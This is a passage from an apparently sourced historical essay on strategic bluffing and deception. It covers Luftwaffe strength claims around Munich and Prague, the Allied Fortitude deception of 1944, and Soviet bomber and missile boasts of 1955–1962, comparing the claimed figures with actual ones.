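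| Date | Claim or estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 1935 | Parity with Britain (Hitler) | Fewer than 1,300 combat aircraft built since 1933 |
| Autumn 1938 | 3,000 first-line aircraft | 2,847 on 1 August, without transports |
| 1938–39 | 800 aircraft built a month | 436 a month in 1938, 691 in 1939 |
| September 1939 | 4,300 first-line aircraft | 3,609 without transports, 4,161 with them; 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft |

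The claimed strength of the German air force in 1938 was nearly accurate, but at the August serviceability rate only about 1,600 of its 2,847 aircraft could have flown, with very little in reserve. The claim that Germany was building 800 aircraft a month was much less accurate and arguably more frightening, because at that rate it could have replaced a force of 3,000 in under four months.

Differences in counting rules also make the figures hard to compare. According to the notes to a table of British and German strength on ibiblio, the British figures are the number of aircraft squadrons were supposed to have, while the German figures are the number units actually had, including transports. The figure of 4,300 is close to 4,161 but about 50 per cent higher than Overy's 2,893. Someone could therefore use accurate figures to argue either that the Luftwaffe was hugely powerful or that its strength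 was a sham.

### Munich, September 1938

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, and threatened to take it by force. Britain and France accepted the demand at Munich at the end of the month. The negotiations took place amid fear of German bombing. After flying back from his second meeting with Hitler, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that he had looked down at the Thames and imagined German bombers flying the same course.

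British military advisers had been warning ministers about the German air force for years. In March 1938 the chiefs of staff wrote that Germany would dominate the air in a war over Czechoslovakia and might use the entire Luftwaffe against Britain. They expected an attack in 1938 to do more damage than one in 1939, because fewer defences were ready. The British government was therefore already very pessimistic when Lindbergh and Vuillemin gave their opinions.

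The German air force could not have carried out a devastating attack on Britain in 1938. In August a staff officer of Luftflotte 2, the air fleet responsible for operations against Britain, expected no more than pinpricks. In late September its commander, General Hellmuth Felmy, told the high command that he lacked the means for a war of destruction against England. Under German plans, the air fleets supporting the invasion of Czechoslovakia were to destroy the Czech air force, disrupt mobilisation and help the army, and attacks on the population had the lowest priority. In the west, the plan dealt with the French air force and the German frontier.

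The British error owed more to British theory than to German bluffing. Baldwin had said years earlier that the bomber would always get through. The Air Staff planned around a worst case in which Germany tried to win quickly by breaking civilian morale, and John Slessor, its director of plans, later admitted how heavily the idea of a "knock-out blow" had influenced its thinking. German airmen were less sure that cities would collapse. Murray notes that, unlike their British counterparts, they thought civil defence could appreciably reduce casualties. In the opening section's model, British doctrine had inflated L, the loss from resisting a real threat, and the Luftwaffe's reputation raised p, the belief that the threat was real. Britain stood to lose little directly by yielding, because the territory was Czechoslovakia's.

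Murray nevertheless doubts that fear of the German air force was decisive in London. By September many of the leading appeasers thought that Britain and France could win a war, and late in the month the British military came round to much the same view. But the memory of 1914–18 kept alive a horror of the losses a war would bring. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the cabinet that he could not justify an action that would bring "such untold suffering". A correct count of German bombers might have eased some fears, but it would not have removed the main objection to another European war. A contemporary article, *The German Air Force* (1939), describes the air claims only as an influence on opinion at the time of Munich.

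The effect was stronger in Paris. A year earlier a French military leader had spoken of a "forest of guns" that would keep German aircraft away from the Maginot Line. Murray finds that panic and a collapse of morale followed Vuillemin's visit. Georges Bonnet, the foreign minister, warned the German ambassador that an attack on Czechoslovakia would mean war, and in the same conversation begged Germany not to force France to honour its obligations. But Vuillemin's verdict was partly about the French air force. At the end of September a senior French general told the British attaché that French cities had no means of defence, and blamed years of neglect of the air force. An accurate report on the Luftwaffe would have improved morale in Paris a little, but France would still have lacked modern fighters. France had also already declined to act without Britain in the Rhineland crisis.

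Hitler had reasons for caution too. A Luftwaffe intelligence memorandum of 25 August, which prosecutors put in evidence at Nuremberg and PHDN reproduces, was based on the assumption that Britain and France would declare war, so German planners were evidently not counting on the bluff. *The Easy War*, the second chapter of Murray's history, available on ibiblio, gives the Luftwaffe's unreadiness as one of Hitler's reasons for settling at Munich instead of invading.

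The Luftwaffe had made almost no preparations to attack Britain in 1938, and it used the year after Munich to solve most of the problems with its new aircraft. Murray therefore finds it surprising that some historians argue Munich saved Britain from the Luftwaffe by buying time. Britain used the year too, so the argument depends on which side gained more, and judging by the figures for August 1938, the Luftwaffe had a lot to gain.

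### The threat to Prague, March 1939

Germany used the Luftwaffe's reputation most directly six months later. Slovakia declared independence under German pressure on 14 March 1939, and Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, travelled to Berlin to plead for what was left of his country. Radio Prague's *March 15, 1939* recounts that Hitler received him at 1.15 the next morning and demanded complete surrender. Hácha at first refused to sign a paper telling his people not to fight. Göring then threatened to flatten Prague, and Hácha collapsed, then signed after he recovered.

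Accounts differ on the wording and the speaker. In Murray's version, Hitler said that half of Prague would lie in ruins within two hours and that hundreds of bombers would get the order to take off at six in the morning. The Nuremberg judgment, as PHDN gives it, attributes the threat to Göring. So did the American prosecutor who read the threat out in court in 1945, according to a report in Papers Past. A newspaper story in the Australian archive Trove put the number of waiting bombers at 800.

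Germany could have carried out part of its threat to bomb Prague in March 1939. The city was close to German airfields, and twin-engined bombers that were inadequate against Britain could reach it easily. By September 1939 the Luftwaffe had 1,180 bombers and 366 dive bombers, so it could probably have sent hundreds in March. It is harder to believe that it could have sent 800, because in August 1938 the whole bomber force had 789 crews, more than half of them only partly trained.

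The Luftwaffe probably could not have destroyed half of Prague in two hours. German industry produced few bombs, and Erhard Milch, Göring's deputy at the air ministry, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler rejected requests to make more until 12 October 1939 (transcript, Harvard Law School collection, 1946). In the same month as the threat, General Albert Kesselring, a former chief of the Luftwaffe staff, also doubted that the average bomber crew could hit its target accurately at night or in bad weather. Bombers taking off at six would have reached Prague in daylight, and a city is a large target, so cloud was a bigger problem than darkness. Teaching the Holocaust (2018) mentions "nasty weather" on 15 March, which may have been bad enough to ground the bombers or may only have made the marching unpleasant. Less than six months later, bad weather did stop a planned all-out attack on Warsaw on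 the opening day of the Polish campaign.

The threat therefore exaggerated a real capability, and it may have been empty on that one morning. Hácha could not check, because he was in a foreign capital in the middle of the night, exhausted, with a few hours to decide. According to Our Beautiful Prague, a popular website that gives no source for the story, he later told a friend that Hitler's shouting had not moved him, and that he gave in when Göring, smiling, talked of razing the old city, because he believed Göring could do it.

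German troops already had orders to march and would have come whatever Hácha did, but the threat of bombing secured an unopposed occupation. Hácha ordered his army not to resist, according to German History in Documents and Images, and German soldiers crossed the border at six o'clock. Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland, so he might well have signed even without Göring's threat. The threat to Prague gave him a reason to sign at once, and one he could explain to his people.

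### What the exaggeration cost Germany

The German occupation of Prague did more than any air display to turn Britain against Hitler. Public outrage pushed the government into a serious commitment on the continent, including a guarantee to Poland, and ended what Murray calls its "business-as-usual" approach to rearmament. The air programme had been growing since the parity scare of 1935. A 1939 article in Papers Past reports that the Royal Air Force had reached its target of 2,370 first-line aircraft at home by the end of March. By that spring British factories were building aircraft almost as fast as German ones, and British production overtook German production in 1940.

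German exaggeration was only part of the reason Britain rearmed, because Britain would have had to respond to the Luftwaffe's real growth anyway. But Hitler claimed air parity with Britain before he had it and publicized a bomber threat to Britain that his air force could not carry out. This gave British ministers a reason to spend early on rearmament, although until 1937 or 1938 Hitler did not seriously expect to fight Britain. Frightening a rich country with a bluff has a drawback, because the country can make concessions and still rearm.

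The wish to impress distorted the air force itself. Göring wanted a high aircraft count because it would impress Hitler, who could then use it to impress other countries. Advisers wanted 20 to 30 per cent of production to go into spare parts, but Göring refused and put almost everything into complete aircraft for the front line, where people could count them. In the autumn of 1938 the engines in depots amounted to only 4 or 5 per cent of those in service, and mechanics had to strip some aircraft to repair others. This habit lasted through the war.

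Germany's own leaders were also deceived. In July 1939 Hitler and Göring visited the test station at Rechlin, where technicians seeking a bigger share of the defence budget let them think that aircraft still in design or testing were close to production. Göring recalled in 1942 that Hitler had taken "the most serious decisions on the basis of that display."

Senior airmen drew a similarly flattering lesson from Munich. They had watched Londoners dig trenches and queue for gas masks, and concluded that the threat of bombing worked. Felmy, who had told the high command that he could not destroy England, suggested in May 1939 that a terror campaign might break it, but admitted in the same address that he would not have a single air division fully ready for one that summer. Luftwaffe intelligence thought it quite possible that a war in eastern Europe would stay local, despite British and French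 promises. But the panic showed British fear in 1938 and was a poor guide to what Britain would do after Germany occupied Prague. Britain and France declared war on 3 September 1939, two days after Germany invaded Poland.

The fighting then showed that the Luftwaffe was excellent at supporting a fast-moving army, a role few of its displays had featured, and it helped to defeat Poland and France within weeks. Hitler first wanted bases in the Low Countries and northern France for the air war against Britain, as he stated in his October 1939 directive for the western offensive. On 10 August 1940, when the Germans held those bases, their two main air fleets had 1,232 long-range bombers, of which 875 were serviceable, according to HyperWar's *Strength and Serviceability of Luftwaffe Units*. The Luftwaffe had no effective four-engined bomber, because the air ministry had cancelled two early designs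 in 1936 for lack of suitable engines and engineers never fixed the faults of the successor.

The Luftwaffe's lack of depth, which Vuillemin had missed, proved harder to fix than its shortage of aircraft. Davie (2021), in *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness during the Second World War?*, finds that in 1938 squadrons had one crew for each aircraft, and that the training schools could replace expected losses or man a larger force, but not both. The Luftwaffe had 5,446 first-line aircraft in May 1940 and 5,599 in June 1941, after a year of fighting Britain. Because it had other fronts to supply, it could concentrate only 3,032 of them for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

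## Operation Fortitude and the phantom army of 1944

Operation Fortitude was the Allied deception that protected the invasion of Normandy on 6 June 1944. Britain and the United States were already at war with Germany and wanted to keep its divisions in the wrong place, not to win a concession as Göring had with his threat to Prague. They invented a threat to the Pas de Calais, the stretch of French coast nearest to England, so that the German troops guarding it would stay there while the real landing took place about 250 kilometres to the south-west. Fortitude is the best-documented case of how a false army becomes believable, because British files survive and the Americans captured German ones.

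Balkoski (2014), in *A Bodyguard of Lies*, traces Fortitude's aims to an appendix of the invasion plan. The deceivers had to make the Germans expect the main assault in or east of the Pas de Calais and keep them unsure of the date. After the landing, they had to hold as many German forces as possible in that area for at least fourteen days. The northern half of the operation threatened Norway from Scotland. Both halves belonged to a wider plan, Bodyguard, which also threatened the Balkans.

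### An army group in Kent

The phantom army, the First United States Army Group or FUSAG, began as a real headquarters. According to *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, an encyclopedia article, the Americans had formed it for administrative purposes and never used it, and the Germans had already learned of it by intercepting radio messages. The planners assigned it fictitious forces and replaced its commander with George Patton, whom the Germans considered the Allies' most daring general. Patton was available because he had disgraced himself by slapping two shell-shocked soldiers.

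FUSAG's supposed camps were in Kent and the rest of south-eastern England, the obvious starting point for Calais. Planners changed its make-up over the summer. *Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998) describes 150,000 simulated troops, including nine American and two Canadian divisions. *Fourteenth Army*, an article on the phantom units, lists a version with one American and one British army, in which only three of the twelve divisions existed.

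Real divisions supported the story in two ways. British and Canadian troops moving to join the Normandy landing passed close enough to Kent for German photo interpreters to count them as part of Patton's force. Agents also reported real divisions in the wrong place. In late April an agent told the Germans that the American 6th Armored and 28th Divisions had moved to the Dover area, and another agent confirmed it a few days later, but the divisions were still in Wales and Wiltshire.

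For the imaginary divisions, planners designed shoulder badges and ordered them in quantity, made up names for the commanding officers, and decided which region of the United States each division's recruits came from.

### The agents Germany trusted

Most of the story reached Germany through its own spies. By the end of 1941, Bacon writes, the British security service, MI5, had identified every German agent in the country. Some had changed sides and the British had executed the others. The Twenty Committee, named for the double cross in the Roman numeral XX, decided what the double agents would send.

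Much of what the double agents sent was true and harmless. One agent reported that a British warship was sailing to Gibraltar, after the British had made sure that no German submarine could intercept it. German spies in Spain saw the ship arrive, which raised the agent's reputation.

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, he offered to spy for the Germans after the British turned him down, intending to double-cross the Germans. He got only as far as Lisbon, where he used a map, a guidebook and a few reference works to write reports that he claimed came from England. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 39 of these reports in nine months. One described a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and British intelligence took him on after decrypted messages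 revealed that the German submarine command was preparing to attack it.

From London, Garbo ran 27 fictional sub-agents. If a report proved false, he could blame a sub-agent, and if a sub-agent became inconvenient, the committee could invent a terminal illness for him or pretend that MI5 had arrested him. Brutus, a real Polish air force officer whom the Germans had sent to Britain to spy, posed as a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters so that he could claim to report on Patton's army at first hand.

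Garbo warned the Germans about D-Day. The committee reasoned that a spy so well placed could hardly miss an invasion, and it persuaded the supreme commander to allow a warning too late to be useful. Garbo told his controllers in Madrid to stand by for an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June. They did not decode and forward it until 6.08, when the naval bombardment had already started. Garbo kept his credibility because the delay was the Germans' own fault.

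### Radio traffic and dummies

FUSAG went on the air on 24 April 1944, when a small signals team began to imitate the radio traffic of the whole army group. Ricklefs writes in *Fortitude South* that many operators did not know how to produce messages that would sound familiar to the enemy. They recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts from the recordings. The imitation had to be good because the British believed German listeners could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. When a real unit went silent and left for its port, a few operators from other teams kept transmitting from its old camp.

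The planners also put dummy landing craft in the bays and estuaries of the south-east and lit them at night. At Dover, the architect Basil Spence oversaw a fake oil terminal with pipelines, tanks and jetties. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*, King George VI inspected it and newspapers reported his visit.

The dummies were probably the weakest part of the deception. Ricklefs writes that German pilots recognised and avoided virtually all the fake airfields. This did little harm, because Allied fighters let so few German aircraft through that the Germans depended mainly on spies and radio. Even so, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group defending northern France, grew suspicious because German aircraft could easily photograph Patton's area while the defences over the rest of southern England were almost impenetrable.

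A sick German general, captured in North Africa, saw the real invasion force and still helped the deception. The Allies were sending him home and drove him through the force on his way to London, telling him that Dover was just over the hill.

### The 58th Division

The British 58th Division belonged to the northern half of Fortitude. The British had learned from decrypts that the Germans believed a full British army was in the north, with an American corps attached, and decided to confirm that belief. Garbo's network reported that the British Fourth Army had its headquarters in Edinburgh.

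Brutus, who was supposedly visiting Polish troops in Scotland, then reported a II Corps and the 58th Division at Stirling, and a VII Corps at Dundee. He described their badges carefully. These were good evidence because a passing officer could plausibly notice a badge without seeing any secret papers.

The Germans answered with anxious questionnaires about landings in Denmark, southern Sweden and the German Bight. According to Tavares, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, built up an order of battle for Scotland that closely matched the British story. The German map of Allied forces from the month before D-Day showed troops concentrated around Glasgow, about 40 kilometres from the division's supposed home.

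The planners later put the Fourth Army under Patton, with the 58th Division in its VII Corps. German army maps captured after the invasion showed FUSAG's division areas and corps headquarters almost exactly where the deception plan had put them.

### Feedback from German messages

The Allies could check much of this as they went along. The Germans enciphered their radio messages on a machine called Enigma and believed that nobody could read them, but the British could, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. When Garbo sent a report to Madrid, the Abwehr station there passed it to Berlin by radio, often with its own assessment, so the Twenty Committee could read what the Germans thought of its work. The agent could then disown a report the Germans doubted or add to one they believed.

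Feedback could also mislead the deceivers. The planners in London saw no sign in the decrypts of German troops leaving Norway and concluded that the Scottish deception was working. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from a field manual on battlefield deception, calls this conclusion completely wrong. Hitler kept his troops in Norway because he already considered it his "zone of destiny". Tavares adds that German radio reconnaissance units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Russians, so no one was listening to part of the fake radio traffic from Scotland. He still counts the deception as a partial success, because the troops stayed out of France.

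The decrypts were good evidence of the deception's effect when they contained a German opinion of an agent's report, because they linked German beliefs to the deception. Troops staying in place was weaker evidence, since they could have stayed for many other reasons.

### Magruder's principle

Planners chose Calais partly because the Germans already expected an attack there. Military writers call the rule behind this choice Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John B. Magruder. It says that maintaining an enemy's existing belief is generally easier than changing it with false evidence. The rule follows from Jervis's first hypothesis on misperception.

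In the U.S. Army's account, Normandy is perhaps the most striking application of the principle. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place, and the Allies knew this from decrypts. Hitler had said so in a directive of 3 November 1943, more than two months before the date on the initial Bodyguard plan, so the planners had to give him reasons to keep that view.

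The U.S. Army also cites 131 historical cases, in 110 of which the deceiver had worked with the enemy's preconceptions. Bacon reports a CIA analysis of 131 battles, apparently the same set, in which deceptions of this kind achieved surprise 96 per cent of the time. These figures may overstate the value of working with preconceptions, because someone who already knows that a deception worked can easily conclude that the victim was ready to believe it.

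### Operation Starkey, the invasion that Germany ignored

The Allies had feigned an invasion of nearly the same coast in 1943, but the deception failed. Operation Starkey, part of a larger plan called Cockade, was supposed to convince the Germans that British and Canadian troops would land near Boulogne in early September. The planners wanted to relieve German pressure in Sicily and Russia, and to draw the Luftwaffe into a large air battle that it would lose.

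Allied commanders were unwilling to commit the forces the deception required. The plan called for 2,300 American heavy bomber sorties in fourteen days. General Ira Eaker, commander of the American Eighth Air Force in Britain, objected that his command had flown only 5,356 combat sorties in the previous eight months, and he got the commitment cut to 300. The Eighth Air Force eventually flew 1,841 bomber sorties, many of them with new units still in training. The planners also wanted two battleships as bait, but the Royal Navy refused to risk them. About thirty ships sailed towards Boulogne, and no German ships or aircraft came out to meet them. The Germans did not increase their reconnaissance, and they moved ten divisions out of France.

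Starkey even misled the Allies. According to HistoryNet, Eaker took the German inaction as a sign that the Luftwaffe was close to collapse.

Starkey failed to meet two of the five conditions for a successful bluff, because it contained little real strength and did not match what the Germans feared. Nobody in Berlin thought that the British would make a major landing without battleships. The Germans may also have had a direct warning, since they could unscramble transatlantic telephone calls and reportedly heard Churchill and Roosevelt discuss the deception on 29 July. But the U.S. Army mainly blames the plan's implausibility, arguing that the Germans had too many sources of information on Allied strength for the Allies to control them all.

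This is only partly convincing, because the Germans were badly wrong about Allied strength. Bacon notes that during Cockade they believed there were 51 divisions in the British Isles when there were 17. In October 1943 Alexis von Roenne, head of the German army's intelligence office for the west, wrote that the balance of forces gave the Allies no reason to hold back. The half-hearted display better explains Starkey's failure than any accurate German count does. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, was one of the few who had believed in the landing, and seven weeks later he still could not say whether it had been a feint or a cancelled operation.

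### How many divisions the Germans counted

The false divisions of 1943 stayed on German lists and made the deception of 1944 easier.

| Date | German estimate of divisions in Britain | True number | Excess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, during Cockade | 51 | 17 | 34 | Bacon |
| January 1944 | 55 | 37 | 18 | Tavares |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 | 27 | Tavares; Bacon |

In May 1944, just before the invasion, the Germans overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by about half. Bacon attributes the error mainly to FUSAG, the phantom army group. But the estimate was already 18 divisions too high in January, three months before FUSAG sent its first radio message, so FUSAG probably added to an existing error. Tavares gives a larger overestimate, in which the German high command believed the Allies had as many as 90 divisions for the invasion when they had 44.

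The Germans also overestimated how many troops could cross the Channel at once. Roenne's office believed that the Allies had shipping for 15 divisions. About eight landed on 6 June, which by German reckoning left ships for seven more. Even the true total of 52 divisions would have left plenty of troops in Britain for a second landing, so the overestimate of shipping may have mattered as much as the overestimate of divisions.

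### The Fifteenth Army from June to August

The German Seventh Army held Normandy, and the stronger Fifteenth Army held the Pas de Calais. Before D-Day, the Allies spread the story that the main attack would come at Calais in late July. After the landing, Allied double agents changed the story and reported that Normandy was a feint to draw German reserves away from Calais.

Just before midnight on 8 June, Garbo sent the most important message of his career. He wrote that he had consulted his agents and believed the landings were "a diversionary maneuver designed to draw off enemy reserves", and that the main attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais. Tavares traces the message through the captured German files. Madrid received it late and forwarded it to Berlin. General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations, had given Hitler a copy by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7.30 the next morning Hitler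 had cancelled orders to reinforce Normandy, halting the 1st SS Panzer Division.

Bacon gives a different sequence, in which Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army to Normandy on 9 June, the Allies read the order through Ultra and had an agent send the warning, and Hitler reversed himself on 11 June. Garbo could not have been answering an order of 9 June if he sent his message on the 8th. Tavares's version is more convincing because it rests on the German copy of the message. In both accounts, Hitler changed his mind within about two days.

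Four armoured and mechanised divisions reached Normandy in the first phase of the battle, so the claim in *Fourteenth Army* that no armoured reserves counter-attacked goes too far. Seven other divisions fit for offensive action stayed to defend the Pas de Calais. Bacon counts 19 divisions, some understrength, still waiting in Belgium and Holland.

According to Bacon, the Fifteenth Army waited near Calais until 25 July. Ricklefs says Hitler released only part of the army, on 28 July. By either date, Fortitude had lasted about seven weeks instead of the two its planners had asked for. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) says 22 divisions stayed near Calais through July and August, which is possible only if most of the army remained after the partial release. By the end of July the Americans were breaking out of Normandy, so any division that left Calais in August would have joined a battle Germany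 was already losing.

### How much of this was Fortitude's doing

In *Fortitude*, Hesketh credits the deception with the German failure to reinforce Normandy. He had helped to supply the false information, so he knew the operation from the inside but also had a reason to rate it highly. Tavares follows him closely and argues that Garbo's message of 8 June had a direct effect on the battle. The fighter commander Adolf Galland, whom Bacon quotes, said that the high command delayed sending fighters to France because it thought for a time that Normandy was a feint.

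Other historians, including Mary Barbier, doubt that the deception was essential to the landing's success. They stress that the Germans already expected an attack at Calais. In December 1943, months before FUSAG began transmitting, Hitler had ordered most of his available forces to assemble behind the Fifteenth Army and the right wing of the Seventh. The caption in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Order of Battle OB West* (2020), a map of German positions on 6 June, cites the concentration near Calais as proof that the deceptions worked, although the decision was largely Hitler's own. The deception also did not completely convince the high command. Balkoski notes that a German intelligence brief on 5 June still called the whole front from the Scheldt to Normandy "the most probable place of attack".

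German analysts also inflated the figures themselves. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, which discusses Anthony Cave Brown's 1975 book on Allied deception, treats Roenne's overestimates as self-deception as well as deception. According to an often repeated story that is hard to verify, his office padded its figures because a rival Nazi security service kept cutting them. Roenne also belonged to the circle of officers conspiring against Hitler, which has encouraged speculation about his motives.

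Barbier and other sceptics also point to Allied air power. Bombing had wrecked railways and the bridges over the lower Seine, and German columns could hardly move by day. Some of the divisions at Calais were understrength and short of vehicles. If Hitler had released them on 10 June, many would have arrived late and piecemeal.

Like Garbo, a German agent in Stockholm called Normandy a feint. The British did not control him, and he had reached this conclusion through Swedish military contacts. He might have influenced Hitler even without Garbo.

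The evidence that the deception affected German deployments is strongest for 9 and 10 June, when Hitler ordered some divisions to move and then stopped them within hours of reading Garbo's message. It is weakest for the period before D-Day, when he put his divisions where he had always meant to put them. How much the deception prolonged the Fifteenth Army's wait is harder to judge. The absence of a second invasion should have looked odder as time passed, but the agents kept reporting a force still waiting in Kent, which probably helped to explain the delay.

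### Winding down the fiction

The Allies had to dismantle FUSAG carefully, because a sudden disappearance would have revealed that the army was fake and exposed the agents. The most awkward problem was Patton, whose actual command was the American Third Army, which he had to take to France for the breakout. The planners found FUSAG a new commander and told the Germans that General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had demoted Patton because of his "indiscretions", which was easy to believe given Patton's record.

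On 29 July, with the breakout under way, the Germans awarded Garbo the Iron Cross. FUSAG, the imaginary force that had threatened Calais, lasted into the autumn. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, the Allies used it in September 1944 to threaten airborne landings by imaginary parachute divisions. After the war Garbo met his former Abwehr controller, who told him that the service had believed in him to the end.

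## Khrushchev's bomber and missile claims, 1955–1962

For about six years, many Americans greatly overestimated how many intercontinental bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Communist Party from 1953 to 1964, encouraged the mistake and tried to use it in disputes with the West. He could learn what Americans believed about his weapons from their newspapers, whereas the Allied planners of 1944 had to break German ciphers to learn whether the enemy believed in their phantom army.

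### The bombers of 1955

The M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that NATO called the Bison, first appeared over Moscow on May Day 1954. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations at an air display the next year. Western observers took them for at least twenty. Analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and assumed that the Soviet air force might have forty, although the ten were apparently the only Bisons in existence.

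In July 1955 the Soviet air force showed its first three Tu-95s, large turboprop bombers known as Bears, and American analysts concluded that factories were producing these too. The analysts had expected Soviet designers to follow the American path from propeller bombers to jets and to reach mass production around 1960. The displays suggested that the Soviets were years ahead of that schedule. In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would have to rely mainly on aircraft to attack the United States through 1959, and would therefore put substantial effort into building them. The agencies admitted they could not be confident about the numbers.

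The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. By 1958, better analysis and the first photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had brought the estimates close to reality. Khrushchev attached no demand to the bomber display, and he appears to have gained nothing from it. The supposed Soviet lead, which Americans called the "bomber gap", helped justify the 600 heavy bombers that the United States had by 1961.

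### Rocket threats over Suez

In late October 1956 Israel attacked Egypt, and Britain and France joined in, hoping to regain control of the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to all three governments. He told Britain that some countries could have attacked its coasts without ships or aircraft, using "other means, such as rocket technique" (quoted in Time's *Turn of the Screw*). Because he described only what unnamed countries could have done, he could later deny having threatened anyone. The *Letter from Nikolai Bulganin to Guy Mollet on the Suez Crisis* (1956), addressed to the French prime minister, was blunter about Soviet readiness to use modern weapons to stop the invasion.

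The Soviet Union had no rocket that could reach London from its own territory. Its best missile in service had a range of about 1,200 kilometres, and London is about 1,400 kilometres from Kaliningrad, the westernmost Soviet region. It did have Tu-16 jet bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons to western Europe. Bulganin's threat therefore misrepresented the weapons the Soviet Union could use more than the damage it could do. It was also doubtful that he would carry out the threat, because an attack on Britain or France would have risked war with the United States.

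Britain and France accepted a cease-fire on 6 November, on much weaker terms than they had demanded a day earlier. The next day, the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) judged that this reflected "a sharp turn toward caution" after the Soviet notes. That inference rested on timing, but in the same hours the American government was opposing the invasion and withholding financial help while Britain lost currency reserves. Historians usually give this American pressure more weight than the Soviet rocket threats.

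Keesing's *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower* (1956) records that the United States also rejected a Soviet proposal for joint action in Egypt. On 13 November NATO's commander, General Alfred Gruenther, publicly pointed out that his air units could retaliate with overwhelming force. Time (1956) reported that he had specific authority from the White House. But by then the cease-fire was a week old. Nobody had forced Khrushchev to choose between carrying out his threat and backing down, and he could believe that it had worked.

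### A real missile and an imaginary production line

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour, and no defence existed against it. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of one, the R-7, which Americans called the SS-6. On 4 October the Soviet Union used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021).

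The August test was a real achievement, although Soviet engineers later said that the dummy warhead broke up as it fell back through the atmosphere. The R-7 was also a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a huge launch site with its own railway, and burned a supercooled propellant that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. American analysts later estimated that a crew would need about 16 hours to prepare a second missile on the same pad. They also concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s while engineers developed a smaller missile.

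Khrushchev began claiming mass production of missiles at about the time his government gave up the idea of mass-producing the R-7. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. On 5 February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and added that this was not a threat to anyone. The first Soviet ICBM did not go on combat duty until January 1960. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of that year. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, counts four launchers in mid-1960 and still four a year later. The counts may differ because one is of missiles and the other of launchers.

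In November 1958, between the early boasts and the February announcement, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, which would have ended their occupation rights in West Berlin. He had no operational ICBMs at the time, but West Berlin was exposed because it lay deep inside East Germany and Soviet troops surrounded it. Khrushchev needed the missiles mainly to deter the United States from answering a move against the city with nuclear weapons. A *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department, described the Berlin crisis as part of a new Soviet militancy and suggested that several years of friendlier policy had failed to weaken the Western alliances.

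### Why Americans believed in a missile gap

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, trace the belief partly to Soviet secrecy. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no agent with access to the missile programme. The R-7 test gave Americans good reason to think the programme was succeeding. The *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), written before the first test, had already described Soviet missile work as extensive and very high in priority, although analysts expected a shortage of electronic equipment to limit production until about 1958.

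The CIA took Khrushchev's boasts seriously, though a sensible opponent normally ignores boasts. The Soviet Union had recently launched the first satellite, so it could make claims that would have been absurd from any other country. Early in 1959 Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's guided missiles branch, asked specialists in Soviet broadcasting to analyse Moscow's rocket claims. In June he and his colleague Edward Proctor accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

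American forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers rose quickly after Sputnik. In December 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected up to ten prototype ICBMs to become operational between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958, they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence had already forecast 500 for 1960.

In August 1959, a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft concluded that the Soviet missile programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. The panel had expected 30 to 40 test flights by then, but there had been only 25. From then on, analysts forecast launchers as well as missiles, since a country can fire only as many missiles at once as it has launchers.

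| Date of estimate | Launchers by mid-1961, main estimate | Same, Air Force | Launchers by mid-1963, main estimate | Same, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 (CIA) | About 200 | 400 (CIA) | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
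| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Army and Navy came closest, predicting in June 1961 that there would be "a few" launchers that summer. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, which was likely to benefit most from a large Soviet threat. The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, because spending on Air Force missiles left less money for them. The Arms Control Association is more careful about motives. The Air Force also had an argument for its figures, since the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and hundreds of missiles might have stood in the rest.

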